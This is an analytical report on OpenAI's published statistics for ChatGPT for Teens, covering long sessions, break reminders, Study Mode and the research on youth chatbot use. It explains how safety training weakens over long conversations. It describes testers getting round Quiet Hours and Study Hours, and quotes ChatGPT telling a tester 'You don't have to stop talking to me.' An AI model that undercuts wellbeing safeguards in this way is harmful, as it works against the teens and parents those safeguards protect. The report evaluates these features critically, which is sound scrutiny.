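The Reuters story in Geo News doesn't give the period over which OpenAI counted these teens. The 2% could be the share who have a session of more than three hours on a typical day, in a given week, or at any time since ChatGPT for Teens launched in August.

If 2% of teens have a long session on any given day, the share who have at least one in a 30-day month could be anywhere from 2%, if the same teens do it every day, to 60%, if a different 2% do it each day. If every teen had the same 2% chance each day, about 45% would have at least one. The real share would probably be lower, because teens who have had one long session are more likely than others to have another.

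But if the 2% covers the roughly 50 days between the August launch and the October post, long sessions could be very rare. If each of those teens had only one long session in that time, about one teen in 2,500 would have one on an average day.

Metered data suggest that few young people spend hours with AI every day. Of the roughly 2,070 AI users in the Aura study, even the heaviest averaged slightly less than three hours a day. Occasional long days seem to be more common. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports that a small subset of the children, particularly preteens and young teens, sometimes used AI tools for multiple hours a day on weekends. Maheux, the study's lead author, suggested that children have less parental oversight and more unstructured time on those days. OpenAI could therefore find a higher share of teens using ChatGPT for more than three hours on a Sunday than on a Tuesday.

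### What ends a "straight" session

People take breaks when they use a chatbot for three hours, so OpenAI must allow pauses of some length within a session. Suppose a teen uses ChatGPT from 6:00 to 7:45, has dinner for 20 minutes, and then continues until 9:30. If a session ends after 30 minutes without activity, this is one session of three and a half hours. If it ends after 10 minutes, there are two sessions, both under two hours, and the teen isn't part of the 2%.

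Allowing long gaps between messages in a session can also overstate heavy use. A student who asks ChatGPT a question every 25 minutes while doing homework from 4:00 to 7:30 might spend 20 minutes on it in total. With the 30-minute limit, this would count as one session of more than three hours.

The same rule determines how OpenAI counts teens who follow a break reminder. If a teen uses ChatGPT for two and a half hours, takes a 10-minute break, and then returns for another two hours, OpenAI might count one session of more than three hours or none.

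### Heavy use in shorter sittings

The three-hour threshold leaves out teens who spread their use over the day. Someone who chats for an hour before school, an hour in the afternoon and two hours at night has used ChatGPT for four hours without a long session. The threshold also leaves out a teen who talks to it for 2 hours and 50 minutes every evening, or almost 20 hours a week. But it would include a student who revises for 3 hours and 10 minutes before one exam, at least on that day.

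Survey data suggest that keen users often return to chatbots several times a day. Engadget reports that 12% of American teens in Pew's survey used chatbots several times a day and another 4% used them "almost constantly". That 4% is twice the maximum share OpenAI reports for long sessions. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Pew asked about all chatbots and let teens decide what "almost constantly" meant. Still, a teen who opens ChatGPT 40 times a day for three minutes each time spends two hours on it without a long session.

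The time of day also matters, since two hours with a chatbot after midnight on a school night could do more harm than four on a Saturday afternoon. According to another Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) article on the Aura study, the researchers looked separately at school hours, after-school hours and nighttime to assess when AI use might replace sleep or attention in class. OpenAI's three-hour figure would not include a teen who loses two hours of sleep to ChatGPT.

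OpenAI could cover most of these cases by publishing the share of teens whose total daily use exceeds one, two and three hours, and the share who use ChatGPT late at night. Neither measure would depend much on where one session ends and the next begins.

### How many teenagers have long sessions

OpenAI's figure of less than 2% means fewer than 200,000 people for every 10 million teen users. OpenAI has not published an official count of its teen users, which would be needed to calculate the total. Its October post gives only the 1.2 billion users of all ages, and its large 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT excluded users under 18, as Gizmodo noted.

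The Wall Street Journal's unofficial figure of about 100 million weekly users under 18 would put the limit at roughly 2 million worldwide. For the United States, Engadget reports that 59% of teens in Pew's survey had used ChatGPT. That would be about 12 million of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, and 2% of them is about 250,000. This is probably too high for regular users, since some of the 12 million may have tried ChatGPT only once.

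The true number could be higher because OpenAI's teen group leaves out some minors. Suppose the group includes 88 million of 100 million minors, and 2% of those 88 million have long sessions, while 5% of the other 12 million do. The total would be 2.36 million, which is 600,000 more than OpenAI would count. The 5% is invented, but a higher rate is plausible among teens who avoid the teen mode's limits.

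"Fewer than 2%" of teenagers can therefore still be a large number of people. At OpenAI's size, even a problem affecting one in 100 of these heavy users could involve thousands of them, though that size doesn't make long sessions more dangerous for each teen.

### How much of the average comes from long sessions

The two headline figures can be combined if both describe the same teens on the same day. If exactly 2% use ChatGPT for three hours and the mean for everyone is 15 minutes, the heavy users contribute 0.02 × 180, or 3.6 minutes, to the mean, which is 24% of all the time teens spend on ChatGPT. The remaining 11.4 minutes come from the other 98%, who average 11.6 minutes each.

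Three hours is the minimum for this group. If its members averaged five hours, they would account for 6 of the 15 minutes that teens average overall, or 40% of all use, and the other teens would average about 9 minutes.

The calculation fails if the 2% covers a longer period. A teen who has one long session a month adds far less to the average than one who has a long session every day. The table shows the difference, assuming that 2% of teens each have exactly one three-hour session in the period.

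| Period covered by the 2% | Share of teens with a long session on an average day | Minutes added to the mean | Share of a 15-minute mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 2% | 3.6 | 24% |
| One week | 0.29% | 0.51 | 3.4% |
| 30 days | 0.07% | 0.12 | 0.8% |

Long sessions could therefore account for a quarter of teens' time on ChatGPT or less than a hundredth of it. If the 2% refers only to teens who use ChatGPT on a given day, and 40% of teens do, then 0.8% of all teens have a long session that day, which would add 1.4 minutes to an average over all teens. If OpenAI's "average" is a median, the two figures can't be combined this way.

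### One learning request in three hours

To explain long sessions, OpenAI said in its October post that more than 80% of the teens who used ChatGPT for over three hours sent at least one learning-related request.

This counts against the idea that nearly all of these teens spend the time on companionship or role-play. Three hours is also a normal length for exam revision or a coding project, so a teacher would probably welcome some of these sessions.

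But one request is a very low threshold. A student who spends the whole evening on chemistry would meet it, and so would someone who asks for help with a French verb and then talks about a breakup for three hours.

Long sessions also give teens many chances to send a request about learning, even if such requests are rare. If a session has 100 messages and each has a 1.6% chance of being about learning, about 80% of sessions will contain at least one. Real requests come in clusters, since a student who asks one algebra question often asks another, so the share of learning messages would probably have to be higher than 1.6% to reach 80%. Even so, the result is compatible with learning being a minor part of these sessions.

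The result also doesn't distinguish heavy users from other teenagers. OpenAI's July figure for practical use among all teens was nearly nine in ten. It covers a broader category and perhaps a different period, so the lower figure for heavy users doesn't show that they study less. But it does show that sending one learning request is ordinary for a teen on ChatGPT.

The remaining teens, fewer than 20%, sent no learning requests. That could be up to 40,000 of every 10 million teen users. They may have been writing stories, playing games, making pictures or looking for company.

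To show what teens use long sessions for, OpenAI would have to report the share of messages or time spent on each topic. Researchers can classify young people's conversations from more than one message. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) identified the topics that 3,363 Americans aged 17 and under discussed with AI apps, based on what they typed. OpenAI can see both sides of the conversation and could apply a similar method to long sessions alone.

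### Do heavy users have worse mental health?

Several studies have found that young people who rely on chatbots for emotional reasons are lonelier or more distressed. The JED Foundation's survey, reported by NPR, is one example, although turning to AI when in distress isn't the same as using it for hours.

*Are Lonely Youngsters Turning to Chatbots for Companionship?* (Herbener and Damholdt, 2025) reports a similar result from a survey of about 1,600 Danish high-school students. Those who used chatbots for emotionally supportive conversations reported more loneliness and less social support than students who didn't use chatbots. As with the JED survey, the data can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

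A link between heavy use and depression could appear even if chatbots did no harm. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 teenagers are depressed for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. If 6% of the depressed teens have long sessions because they can't sleep or have nobody to talk to, compared with 1.5% of the others, the heavy users would be 60 depressed teens and 135 others, or just under 2% of the total. Nearly a third of the heavy users would be depressed, compared with a tenth of all the teens.

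Following the same teenagers over time can help show whether AI dependence or mental health problems came first. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 adolescents in China twice for *AI Technology Panic*. The share with signs of AI dependence rose from 17% to 24% between the surveys. Adolescents who had more anxiety and depression at first tended to be more dependent on AI later, but earlier dependence did not predict later mental health problems. Using AI to escape or socialize, rather than for entertainment or learning, explained the link between earlier mental health problems and later dependence.

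This is the best evidence here that distressed teens turn to AI. But the researchers measured dependence with a questionnaire instead of recording hours of use, and an unmeasured cause such as trouble at home could still have influenced both distress and dependence. Their data also come from before early 2024, when chatbots were much less capable and less convincing as companions, so a harmful effect could have emerged since then.

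*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) found that adults who used AI more often had modestly more symptoms of depression. Its online survey covered all 50 states. According to HMP Global Learning Network, 20,847 people with an average age of 47 answered it in April and May 2025, and a standard nine-item questionnaire measured their symptoms. About 10% used AI at least once a day, so the study's "heavy" users included many who used it much less than teens with three-hour sessions.

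### What experiments have shown

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment on chatbots and loneliness, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

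Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the study, socialized less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. Voice initially seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavier users.

The link between heavy use and loneliness in this study is a correlation, though people sometimes cite it as proof that heavy use causes loneliness because the study was a randomized trial. The researchers randomized the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, so lonely people may have talked more. Participants also averaged only a little over five minutes a day, so the trial provides little information about three-hour sessions.

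A later trial, *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested the chatbot's personality more directly by varying how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with its users. The experiments involved about 3,500 people. Over four weeks, users enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship. A month of regular use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

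The researchers assigned the personality at random, so this finding is stronger evidence of cause than the link between time and loneliness. It supports the teen mode's limits on romantic language and emotional dependence. It also suggests why long use could be a warning sign, since people may keep coming back to a chatbot they no longer enjoy as much.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That figure covers users of all ages, but it shows that a group far smaller than 2% can still matter. If the rate were the same among teens, up to 13 times as many could have long sessions as show signs of attachment, and the two groups might barely overlap.

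None of these studies randomly varied how long teenagers used a chatbot. A trial that capped daily use for some volunteers but not others could show whether cutting back improves sleep or mood, or reduces loneliness. For now, it is reasonable to treat hours of daily use as a sign that a teen may be struggling, but it is unclear whether the chatbot is making things worse.

### Safeguards weaken in long conversations

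OpenAI itself has given a more direct reason to worry about long use. In *Helping people when they need it most*, a post from August 2025, it said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, it said, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

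A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far. In a short exchange, that is mostly the user's request. After hundreds of messages, it also includes a long history, which may contain a shared story, a role the model has adopted, or earlier replies that each went slightly further than the last. A request the model would refuse in a new chat can then seem to follow naturally from the earlier messages.

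OpenAI has since reported progress, saying in October 2025 that its latest model at the time stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations on its own tests of sensitive topics. Those tests used deliberately difficult cases, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. But a teen in distress may send many sensitive messages in one evening. If each of 20 replies had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 64%. This example shows how small risks add up, but it doesn't estimate the risk for today's teens, because failures are unlikely to be fully independent and ChatGPT now has newer models.

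Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026) still listed the problem among the teen mode's limits at launch and noted that OpenAI said it was working on it. Outsiders have tested how the mode responds to teens in crisis, but the October usage figures don't include failure rates by conversation length.

A long conversation is also different from a long session. A teen could spend three hours on ChatGPT but start a new chat for every homework problem, so no conversation becomes very long. Another might return to the same chat for 10 minutes every night for two months. That conversation would total about 10 hours, but the teen would stay below the 15-minute average and far below the three-hour threshold. To estimate how many teens are exposed to weaker safeguards, OpenAI would need to count the messages in their longest conversations as well as the hours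 in their longest sessions.

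## Whether break reminders shorten use

For teens without Quiet Hours, break reminders are the main way ChatGPT interrupts a long session. As evidence that the reminders work, OpenAI reports that nearly half of the teen conversations with one stopped or paused soon afterwards. That result depends on when reminders appear and how many of those conversations were about to end anyway.

### When ChatGPT shows a reminder

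OpenAI introduced break reminders for users of all ages on 4 August 2025. One reminder showed users a note that they had been chatting for a while and the question "is this a good time for a break?", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appeared so that they felt "natural and helpful", according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025).

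OpenAI said at the time that it did not judge ChatGPT by how long people spent on it. MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* says the goal was for people to leave once they had done what they came for. 9to5Mac says OpenAI looks at return visits instead of session length. By that measure, a teen who stops at 9:00 and comes back at 9:30 counts as a success, even if their total time on ChatGPT doesn't fall.

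OpenAI made the reminders more frequent for teens in July 2026 but did not say how frequent. A CNN report on the August launch, carried by NBC Palm Springs as *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, says teens get a reminder after using ChatGPT for 90 minutes within a three-hour period. OpenAI's July and August posts don't mention this threshold, and its help page says only that reminders "may encourage breaks".

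Under the reported rule, most teens would rarely see a reminder. If teens average 15 minutes a day, at most one in six could reach 90 minutes on a given day, and only if the others didn't use ChatGPT at all. A teen who chats for 85 minutes at 4:00 and again for 85 minutes at 8:00 would not get a reminder.

The rule also means that teens who use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break should have seen a reminder about halfway through. Either they carried on for another 90 minutes or the reminder never appeared.

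### Two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts

Outside testing suggests that reminders often don't appear. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens between late August and late September 2026 and saw two break reminders. Both came in conversations of more than 150 messages, which the testers equated to about an hour and a half. In three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over different chats, the testers got no reminders. They concluded that reminders appear to depend on the length of a single chat rather than a teen's total time in the app.

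This is hard to reconcile with the 90-minute rule, because testers who were active for at least half of each three-hour session should have seen a reminder in every one.

The two reminders that did appear don't fit the rule well either. One came about 40% of the way through its conversation and the other about 60%, which would be 36 and 54 minutes into a 90-minute chat. If both came at the 90-minute mark, the chats must have lasted about 3 hours 45 minutes and 2 hours 30 minutes, unless the testers had already spent time in other chats.

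The single-chat explanation fits these results, but two reminders are too few to establish how the system works. OpenAI may trigger reminders by the number of messages, or show them only to some accounts. The 90-minute rule may not yet have been active on the test accounts, since the Institute found that some announced features arrived more than four weeks after launch.

Testers could easily run a better test with 20 new teen accounts, using each for two hours at the same pace. They would keep to one chat on half of the accounts and start a new chat every 10 minutes on the rest. If reminders appeared only on the accounts that kept to one chat, the single-chat explanation would be much more convincing.

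An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters, in a story carried by Geo News, that the assessment's testing does not "accurately reflect" how the teen safeguards work, because parental controls and alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked. Break reminders don't require a linked account, so the delay doesn't explain why the testers saw so few. OpenAI also reviewed a draft of the assessment before publication, and the only response the Institute describes in detail is about linking.

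The Institute overstates its evidence when it says that break reminders "rarely change the outcome" of conversations, because it saw only two reminders. Its testers were also following a plan, so whether they kept typing after a reminder doesn't show what a tired 15-year-old would do.

### California's three-hour rule

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, also requires break reminders for minors. Since 1 January 2026, operators have had to show a notice to users they know are minors at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

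The law probably covers ChatGPT, although OpenAI presents it as a general-purpose tool. The definition of a companion chatbot includes systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but teenagers also use ChatGPT for personal conversations. The definition depends on what a system can do, which would weaken an argument by OpenAI that ChatGPT isn't designed for companionship.

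A reminder after 90 minutes would meet the three-hour requirement, but one that tracks single chats might not. The Institute's testers worked from the San Francisco Bay Area on accounts registered to teenagers, so the law's protections for minors would have applied to similar sessions by real teens. Their results don't prove a violation, because a session of exactly three hours could end just before a notice was due, and a court might not treat several chats as one continuing interaction.

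The requirement also applies only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor. A stated age of 14 would presumably be enough, but it is less clear whether an estimate from age prediction counts as knowledge. A teen whom OpenAI has classed as an adult might get no legally required reminder.

### Chats that would have ended anyway

Reuters reported that, according to OpenAI, teens "took a break or ended the chat within five minutes" in nearly half of the conversations in which ChatGPT showed them a break reminder. This is a share of conversations, not of teenagers, so a teen who got reminders in 20 conversations counts 20 times.

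The claim describes what happened after the reminder, but not what would have happened without it. Someone who has been on ChatGPT for 90 minutes might have stopped soon anyway because they were nearly finished with their homework or about to go to bed. To find the effect of the reminder, OpenAI would need to compare these conversations with similar ones without a reminder.

Suppose, for example, that the time left in a chat when a reminder would appear follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of the chat ending in the next minute is the same however long it has lasted. If the average time left is *m* minutes, the share of chats that end within five minutes of that point is 1 − e^(−5/*m*).

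If chats had an average of 10 minutes left, 39% would end within five minutes without a reminder. If the average were 7.2 minutes, half would. The table shows, for each case, how many of the endings the reminder would have to account for if half of the chats with a reminder end within five minutes.

| Average time left without a reminder | Chats that end within five minutes anyway | Effect of the reminder if half end |
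|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15% | Up 35 percentage points |
| 10 minutes | 39% | Up 11 percentage points |
| 7.2 minutes | 50% | None |
| 5 minutes | 63% | Down 13 percentage points |

OpenAI's result is therefore compatible with reminders shortening chats a lot, having no effect, or even lengthening them. To judge which is closest to the truth, we would need to know how long teens' chats usually continue past the point where a reminder would appear, but without one. OpenAI could calculate that from its records of teen chats before it introduced reminders, but Reuters reports no such figure.

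Real chats probably don't follow this distribution exactly. If people who have chatted for 90 minutes tend to go on for hours, few chats would end in the next five minutes without a reminder, so the reminder would account for more of the chats that did end then. It would account for fewer if most of these people are students close to finishing an assignment, since many would soon stop anyway.

Even a reminder that works could save very little time. In the second row, a reminder that shortened the average time left from 10 minutes to 7.2 would raise the share from 39% to 50%, but it would save only 2.8 minutes per conversation. After 90 minutes of use, that is about 3% of the total time.

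### Whether a new chat counts as stopping

The words "took a break" and "ended the chat" could also cover teens who hardly stopped. Reuters doesn't say how long a pause must be to count as a break. A student who reads an answer, spends 10 minutes working on paper and then asks the next question might count, though they would have done the same without a reminder.

A teen who closes one chat and opens another is still using ChatGPT. If reminders track single chats, as the Institute's testers inferred, this would be a serious flaw in the measure, because starting a new chat would count as a success for the reminder and also postpone the next one. This could happen even if teens weren't avoiding reminders, since many people start a new chat whenever they change the subject.

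A reminder's effect is harder to judge when a teen leaves ChatGPT and soon returns. A teen who walks away for 20 minutes has taken a break, which may help them notice that they are hungry or tired. But if they then chat until 1 a.m., the reminder hasn't protected their sleep. OpenAI could separate these cases by publishing how many teens were using ChatGPT again, in any chat, 10 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours after a reminder.

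Some teens may also stop using ChatGPT and open another chatbot or TikTok instead. OpenAI can't see that in its own data, but device records like those Maheux and colleagues used could show it.

### A trial that would answer the question

OpenAI could settle most of this with a trial that randomly assigned teen accounts to two groups. Teens in the first group would get a reminder when they reached the threshold. For the second group, OpenAI would record when they reached it but show no reminder. Because chance alone would decide who saw the reminder, any consistent difference between the groups afterwards would be its effect.

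The main result should be total minutes on ChatGPT across all chats for the rest of the day. OpenAI could also report how many teens stop within five minutes, how many use ChatGPT after midnight, and whether the effect fades over several weeks as teens get used to dismissing the message. OpenAI should randomize accounts rather than conversations, because otherwise the same teen would see reminders only some of the time, and one evening's reminder could affect the next evening's use.

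The trial wouldn't have to be large. With about 320 teens in each group and one conversation per teen, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 39% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a change of a minute or two in daily use would take many more teens, but OpenAI has millions of teen users.

Withholding reminders from some teens for an experiment would deny them a protection, and in California OpenAI may not be allowed to withhold a reminder for more than three hours. OpenAI could avoid both problems by comparing two schedules, such as a reminder after 60 minutes and one after 90. Between 60 and 90 minutes, the second group would show what teens do without a reminder, and nobody would get less protection than the reported rule provides. OpenAI could also have used the July change as a test, by introducing the more frequent reminders to a random half of teens a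 few weeks before the rest.

### Reminders and limits in other apps

Evidence from other products suggests such a trial might find that reminders do little to shorten use when users can dismiss them.

The closest comparison is TikTok's time-limit tool for teens, which prompts them after a set amount of use, 60 minutes by default. In October 2024, NPR reported on internal TikTok documents that were readable because of faulty redactions in a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general. In TikTok's tests, teens' average use fell 1.4% with the tool, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The documents also listed improved public trust through media coverage as a measure of the tool's success. TikTok said the lawsuit relied on outdated documents and took them out of context.

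TikTok measured total daily time and found almost no change. The result might have looked impressive if TikTok had instead reported the share of teens who closed the app soon after the prompt.

In *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective as a responsible gambling strategy?* (2014), Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths studied a message that interrupted gamblers after 1,000 consecutive plays. They compared 400,000 sessions from before the message was introduced with 400,000 from afterwards. Nine times as many gamblers stopped at that point when the message appeared, but they were still less than 1% of those who saw it. The study wasn't randomized, and slot machine players are very different from students.

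Limits that people choose for themselves seem to work better. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a randomized trial with about 2,000 American adults who used Android phones. Participants who could set daily limits on their own apps cut their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Unlike a teenager who gets an unrequested message in the middle of a conversation, they had volunteered for the study and decided in advance how much use was enough.

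ChatGPT's nearest equivalent is Quiet Hours. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that it shut the app down for the scheduled period, and that testers could get around it only by changing the device's time zone. Quiet Hours is a much stronger barrier than a reminder, but a parent or teen has to set it up first.

Unlike a slot machine or a video feed, a chatbot can also undercut the reminder with its replies. When the Institute's testers asked ChatGPT, "Can we talk all night?", it agreed, adding a note about the importance of sleep. It told a tester whose friends thought they talked to it too much, "You don't have to stop talking to me." A teen who has just seen a break reminder could get a similar reply in the same conversation.

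## How much of the use is for learning

Long sessions would worry parents less if teenagers spent most of them studying. OpenAI has published four figures on how teens use ChatGPT to learn. In July it said that nearly nine in ten use it in a single week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. In October it said that users with the teen version sent more education-related messages, that about 1.2 million teens used learning visualizations in a week, and that more than 180,000 used Study Mode. OpenAI has not published the share of teens' messages or minutes that goes to schoolwork, which would show more directly how much of their use is for learning.

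### Nearly nine in ten teens

The July category is broad. OpenAI doesn't define the four parts, so "information" could include a football score or a film's start time, and "productivity" could include help writing a text to a coach. A teen who asked only for these might count the same as one who spent the week revising for a biology exam.

As with the learning requests in long sessions, OpenAI counted teens rather than messages, so one qualifying request a week may be enough for a teen to be counted. If every teen sent 20 messages a week and each message had a one in ten chance of falling into the category, about 88% of teens would be counted.

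In Pew's survey, about 84% of American teens who had tried a chatbot had used one for help with schoolwork. Pew asked about all chatbots and set no one-week limit, but its results leave little doubt that schoolwork is a common use. The survey didn't measure how much of teens' time on ChatGPT goes to schoolwork.

### More education-related messages

Without a comparison group or dates, the rise in education-related messages is hard to interpret, because OpenAI launched the teen mode just as many students were going back to school. A teen's messages about schoolwork might have quadrupled, from three a week in July to 12 in September, even without the teen mode.

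The Reuters story in Geo News refers to users "with access" to the teen version, which may mean that OpenAI compared them with teens who didn't have it yet. That would be a much better comparison. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that OpenAI rolled out the features to teen accounts gradually, so some teens had them before others. If OpenAI chose the order at random and compared both groups in the same week, the return to school would affect them equally. But the comparison would be misleading if OpenAI started with countries where school had already begun.

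Study Mode can also raise the number of messages without any increase in schoolwork. A student can paste five equations into ordinary ChatGPT and get all five solutions with one message, while working through them with hints might take 20 messages. Few teens seem to use Study Mode, so this probably explains only a small part of any large rise in messages. OpenAI could avoid the problem by counting assignments or days of study instead of messages.

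### How many teens use the learning tools

ChatGPT can show a learning visualization to a student who didn't ask for one. According to OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can add an interactive module when someone asks about a topic the feature covers, letting them change a formula's variables and watch the graph move. One of OpenAI's sample questions is "How can I find the area of a circle?" A student who asks this and copies the answer might count among the 1.2 million, unless OpenAI counts only those who interact with the module.

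If the Wall Street Journal's unofficial figure of about 100 million weekly users under 18 is right, 1.2% of them used visualizations and 0.18% used Study Mode. These shares would be too low if many teens didn't have the new mode yet. If only 10 million had it, the shares would be 12% and 1.8%.

Teens don't seem especially likely to use the visualizations either. In July, OpenAI said that 18 million people of all ages used its interactive math and science features each week. The 1.2 million teens would be about 7% of that total, while people under 18 make up about 8% of all ChatGPT users. This is surprising because the feature's first topics were aimed at high school and college students. However, the teen and all-ages counts come from different months and may define use differently.

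But many more teens probably study with ChatGPT without these tools. OpenAI said in March that 140 million people a week used ChatGPT to understand math and science concepts. If people under 18 were also 8% of that group, that would be more than 11 million, over nine times the number who used visualizations. The counts for the two tools are therefore a poor measure of learning in general, but they are better evidence that guided help, the kind OpenAI promotes most, is still rare.

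### How Study Mode and homework reminders work

In Study Mode, ChatGPT gives hints and asks questions because it follows extra instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers, scientists and teaching experts, according to *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026). In its August launch post, OpenAI cited research showing that students understand and remember more when they recall material and explain it to themselves than when they only reread it.

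A teen can turn on Study Mode with a switch or by typing "@study" at the start of a message. During Study Hours, ChatGPT adds this prefix to the teen's messages.

When Study Mode is off, a homework reminder may suggest it. The teen mode also has a pop-up that lets students choose how to proceed with an assignment. One option is "Show me the answer", which can appear even when Study Mode is on.

### The homework test

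The Youth AI Safety Institute tested these features on two accounts. One was registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent's account, and the other was registered to a 17-year-old and not linked. In July and early August, testers used each account to submit 40 assignments, attaching each one and asking ChatGPT to complete it. They repeated the test after the launch.

| Setting | Account | Result |
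|---|---|---|
| Study Mode off, before launch | Both | ChatGPT completed about 80% of assignments |
| Study Mode off, after launch | Both | A reminder appeared in 91% of runs; ChatGPT completed 80 of 80 assignments |
| Study Mode on through Study Hours | Age 13, linked | "Show me the answer" appeared in 43% of replies |
| Study Mode on through "@study" | Age 17, not linked | "Show me the answer" appeared in 90% of replies |

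ChatGPT recognized most of the shortcuts and suggested Study Mode, but did the homework anyway. Before the launch, it had left about one assignment in five unfinished. The teen mode may have caused the change, perhaps because ChatGPT now leaves the choice to the student. But OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, as the Institute acknowledges.

The homework also covered a narrow range. The Institute describes only an eighth-grade problem set on the Pythagorean theorem and a high-school history writing task, so the 40 assignments seem to have been repeated runs of these two. ChatGPT might respond differently to a lab report or a take-home exam.

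Study Mode worked better when testers didn't choose "Show me the answer". ChatGPT then typically guided them through the work, and it occasionally declined to complete an assignment even when they did choose that option. The gap between 43% and 90% is hard to interpret because the two accounts differed in age, parental link and how testers turned on Study Mode.

Study Hours were even easier to get around. A teen can return to ordinary ChatGPT by deleting "@study" from the message box once per chat. When testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment.

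The test shows what happens when a student is determined to get the answer, but not how many students accept the suggestion to use Study Mode, because the testers had already decided what to do. A reminder that persuaded a third of teens to work through their homework would be a success, but it would look just as ineffective in this test. OpenAI could publish how often teens switch to Study Mode after a reminder and how many stay in it until they finish the assignment.

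### A default that teens can leave

OpenAI told Fried that it intentionally lets students leave Study Mode during Study Hours, and that it chose a flexible design over a hard parental lock after consulting education experts and teens.

There are good reasons for that choice. A student who has worked through a problem may need the answer to check their work, and one who is stuck may learn more from a worked example than from another hint. A strict lock could also push students to a logged-out session or another chatbot with no study tools. And a default can change behavior without being compulsory, since many people never change it.

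That argument is weaker when students can leave Study Mode with one tap on an option on the screen. A student who is tired or short of time has a strong reason to do so, and the Institute gives the example of a teen with an assignment due in 15 minutes. It wants OpenAI to remove "Show me the answer" whenever Study Mode is on and to enforce the schedule that parents set.

OpenAI could let parents lock Study Mode on and still let students who choose it themselves leave it freely. It could also ask students to attempt a problem before showing them the answer. At the very least, parents who set Study Hours should know that their child can leave Study Mode at any time. The Institute accepts that OpenAI's help center accurately describes Study Hours as a choice of when new chats start in Study Mode, but a parent who sees only the name could easily expect it to do more.

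### The study behind "promising gains"

In July and August, OpenAI said its early evaluation of tools like Study Mode had shown "promising gains in student performance". The study behind this claim involved college students, not teenagers in school, and found a clear gain in only one of two subjects.

OpenAI recruited more than 300 students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The control group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated overviews switched off. The other two groups used different versions of Study Mode. Sessions before each exam nominally lasted 40 minutes.

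In microeconomics, students with access to Study Mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. If the control group had averaged 60 points, for example, the Study Mode groups would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience, they scored slightly higher, but OpenAI couldn't distinguish the difference from chance. The company said technical and onboarding problems had cut into some students' study time.

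OpenAI analyzed everyone who had access to Study Mode, including students who barely used it. This is a sound method because comparing only the most enthusiastic users with the control group would exaggerate the benefit. If anything, including everyone would understate how much Study Mode helps a student who uses it for the whole session.

A bigger limitation for judging ChatGPT for Teens is that the control group had no AI. Most teens on ChatGPT choose between Study Mode and an ordinary answer, and the study didn't compare the two. Ordinary ChatGPT might have produced the same 15% gain, or it might have lowered scores. The study also didn't measure what students remembered weeks later, though OpenAI itself wrote that what matters is whether the gains last.

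OpenAI responded by developing its own set of measures, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which tracks outcomes such as persistence and recall over time. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is skeptical of a company that gets mixed results and then invents a new way to measure its product. The suspicion is reasonable, but exam scores alone can miss a loss of motivation or independence, and finding one would count against OpenAI. The company is also developing the suite, which includes established third-party tests, with the University of Tartu and Stanford researchers. Outsiders can judge the suite better if the results also include ordinary exam scores.

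### Better practice, same exam scores

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a trial at a large high school in Turkey that comes closer to the choice teens face. In fall 2023, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes, from ninth to eleventh grade, took part in four 90-minute math sessions. One group practiced with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which gave hints designed with teachers instead of full solutions.

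Bastani and colleagues published the results in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. When the students then took an exam without any help, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group.

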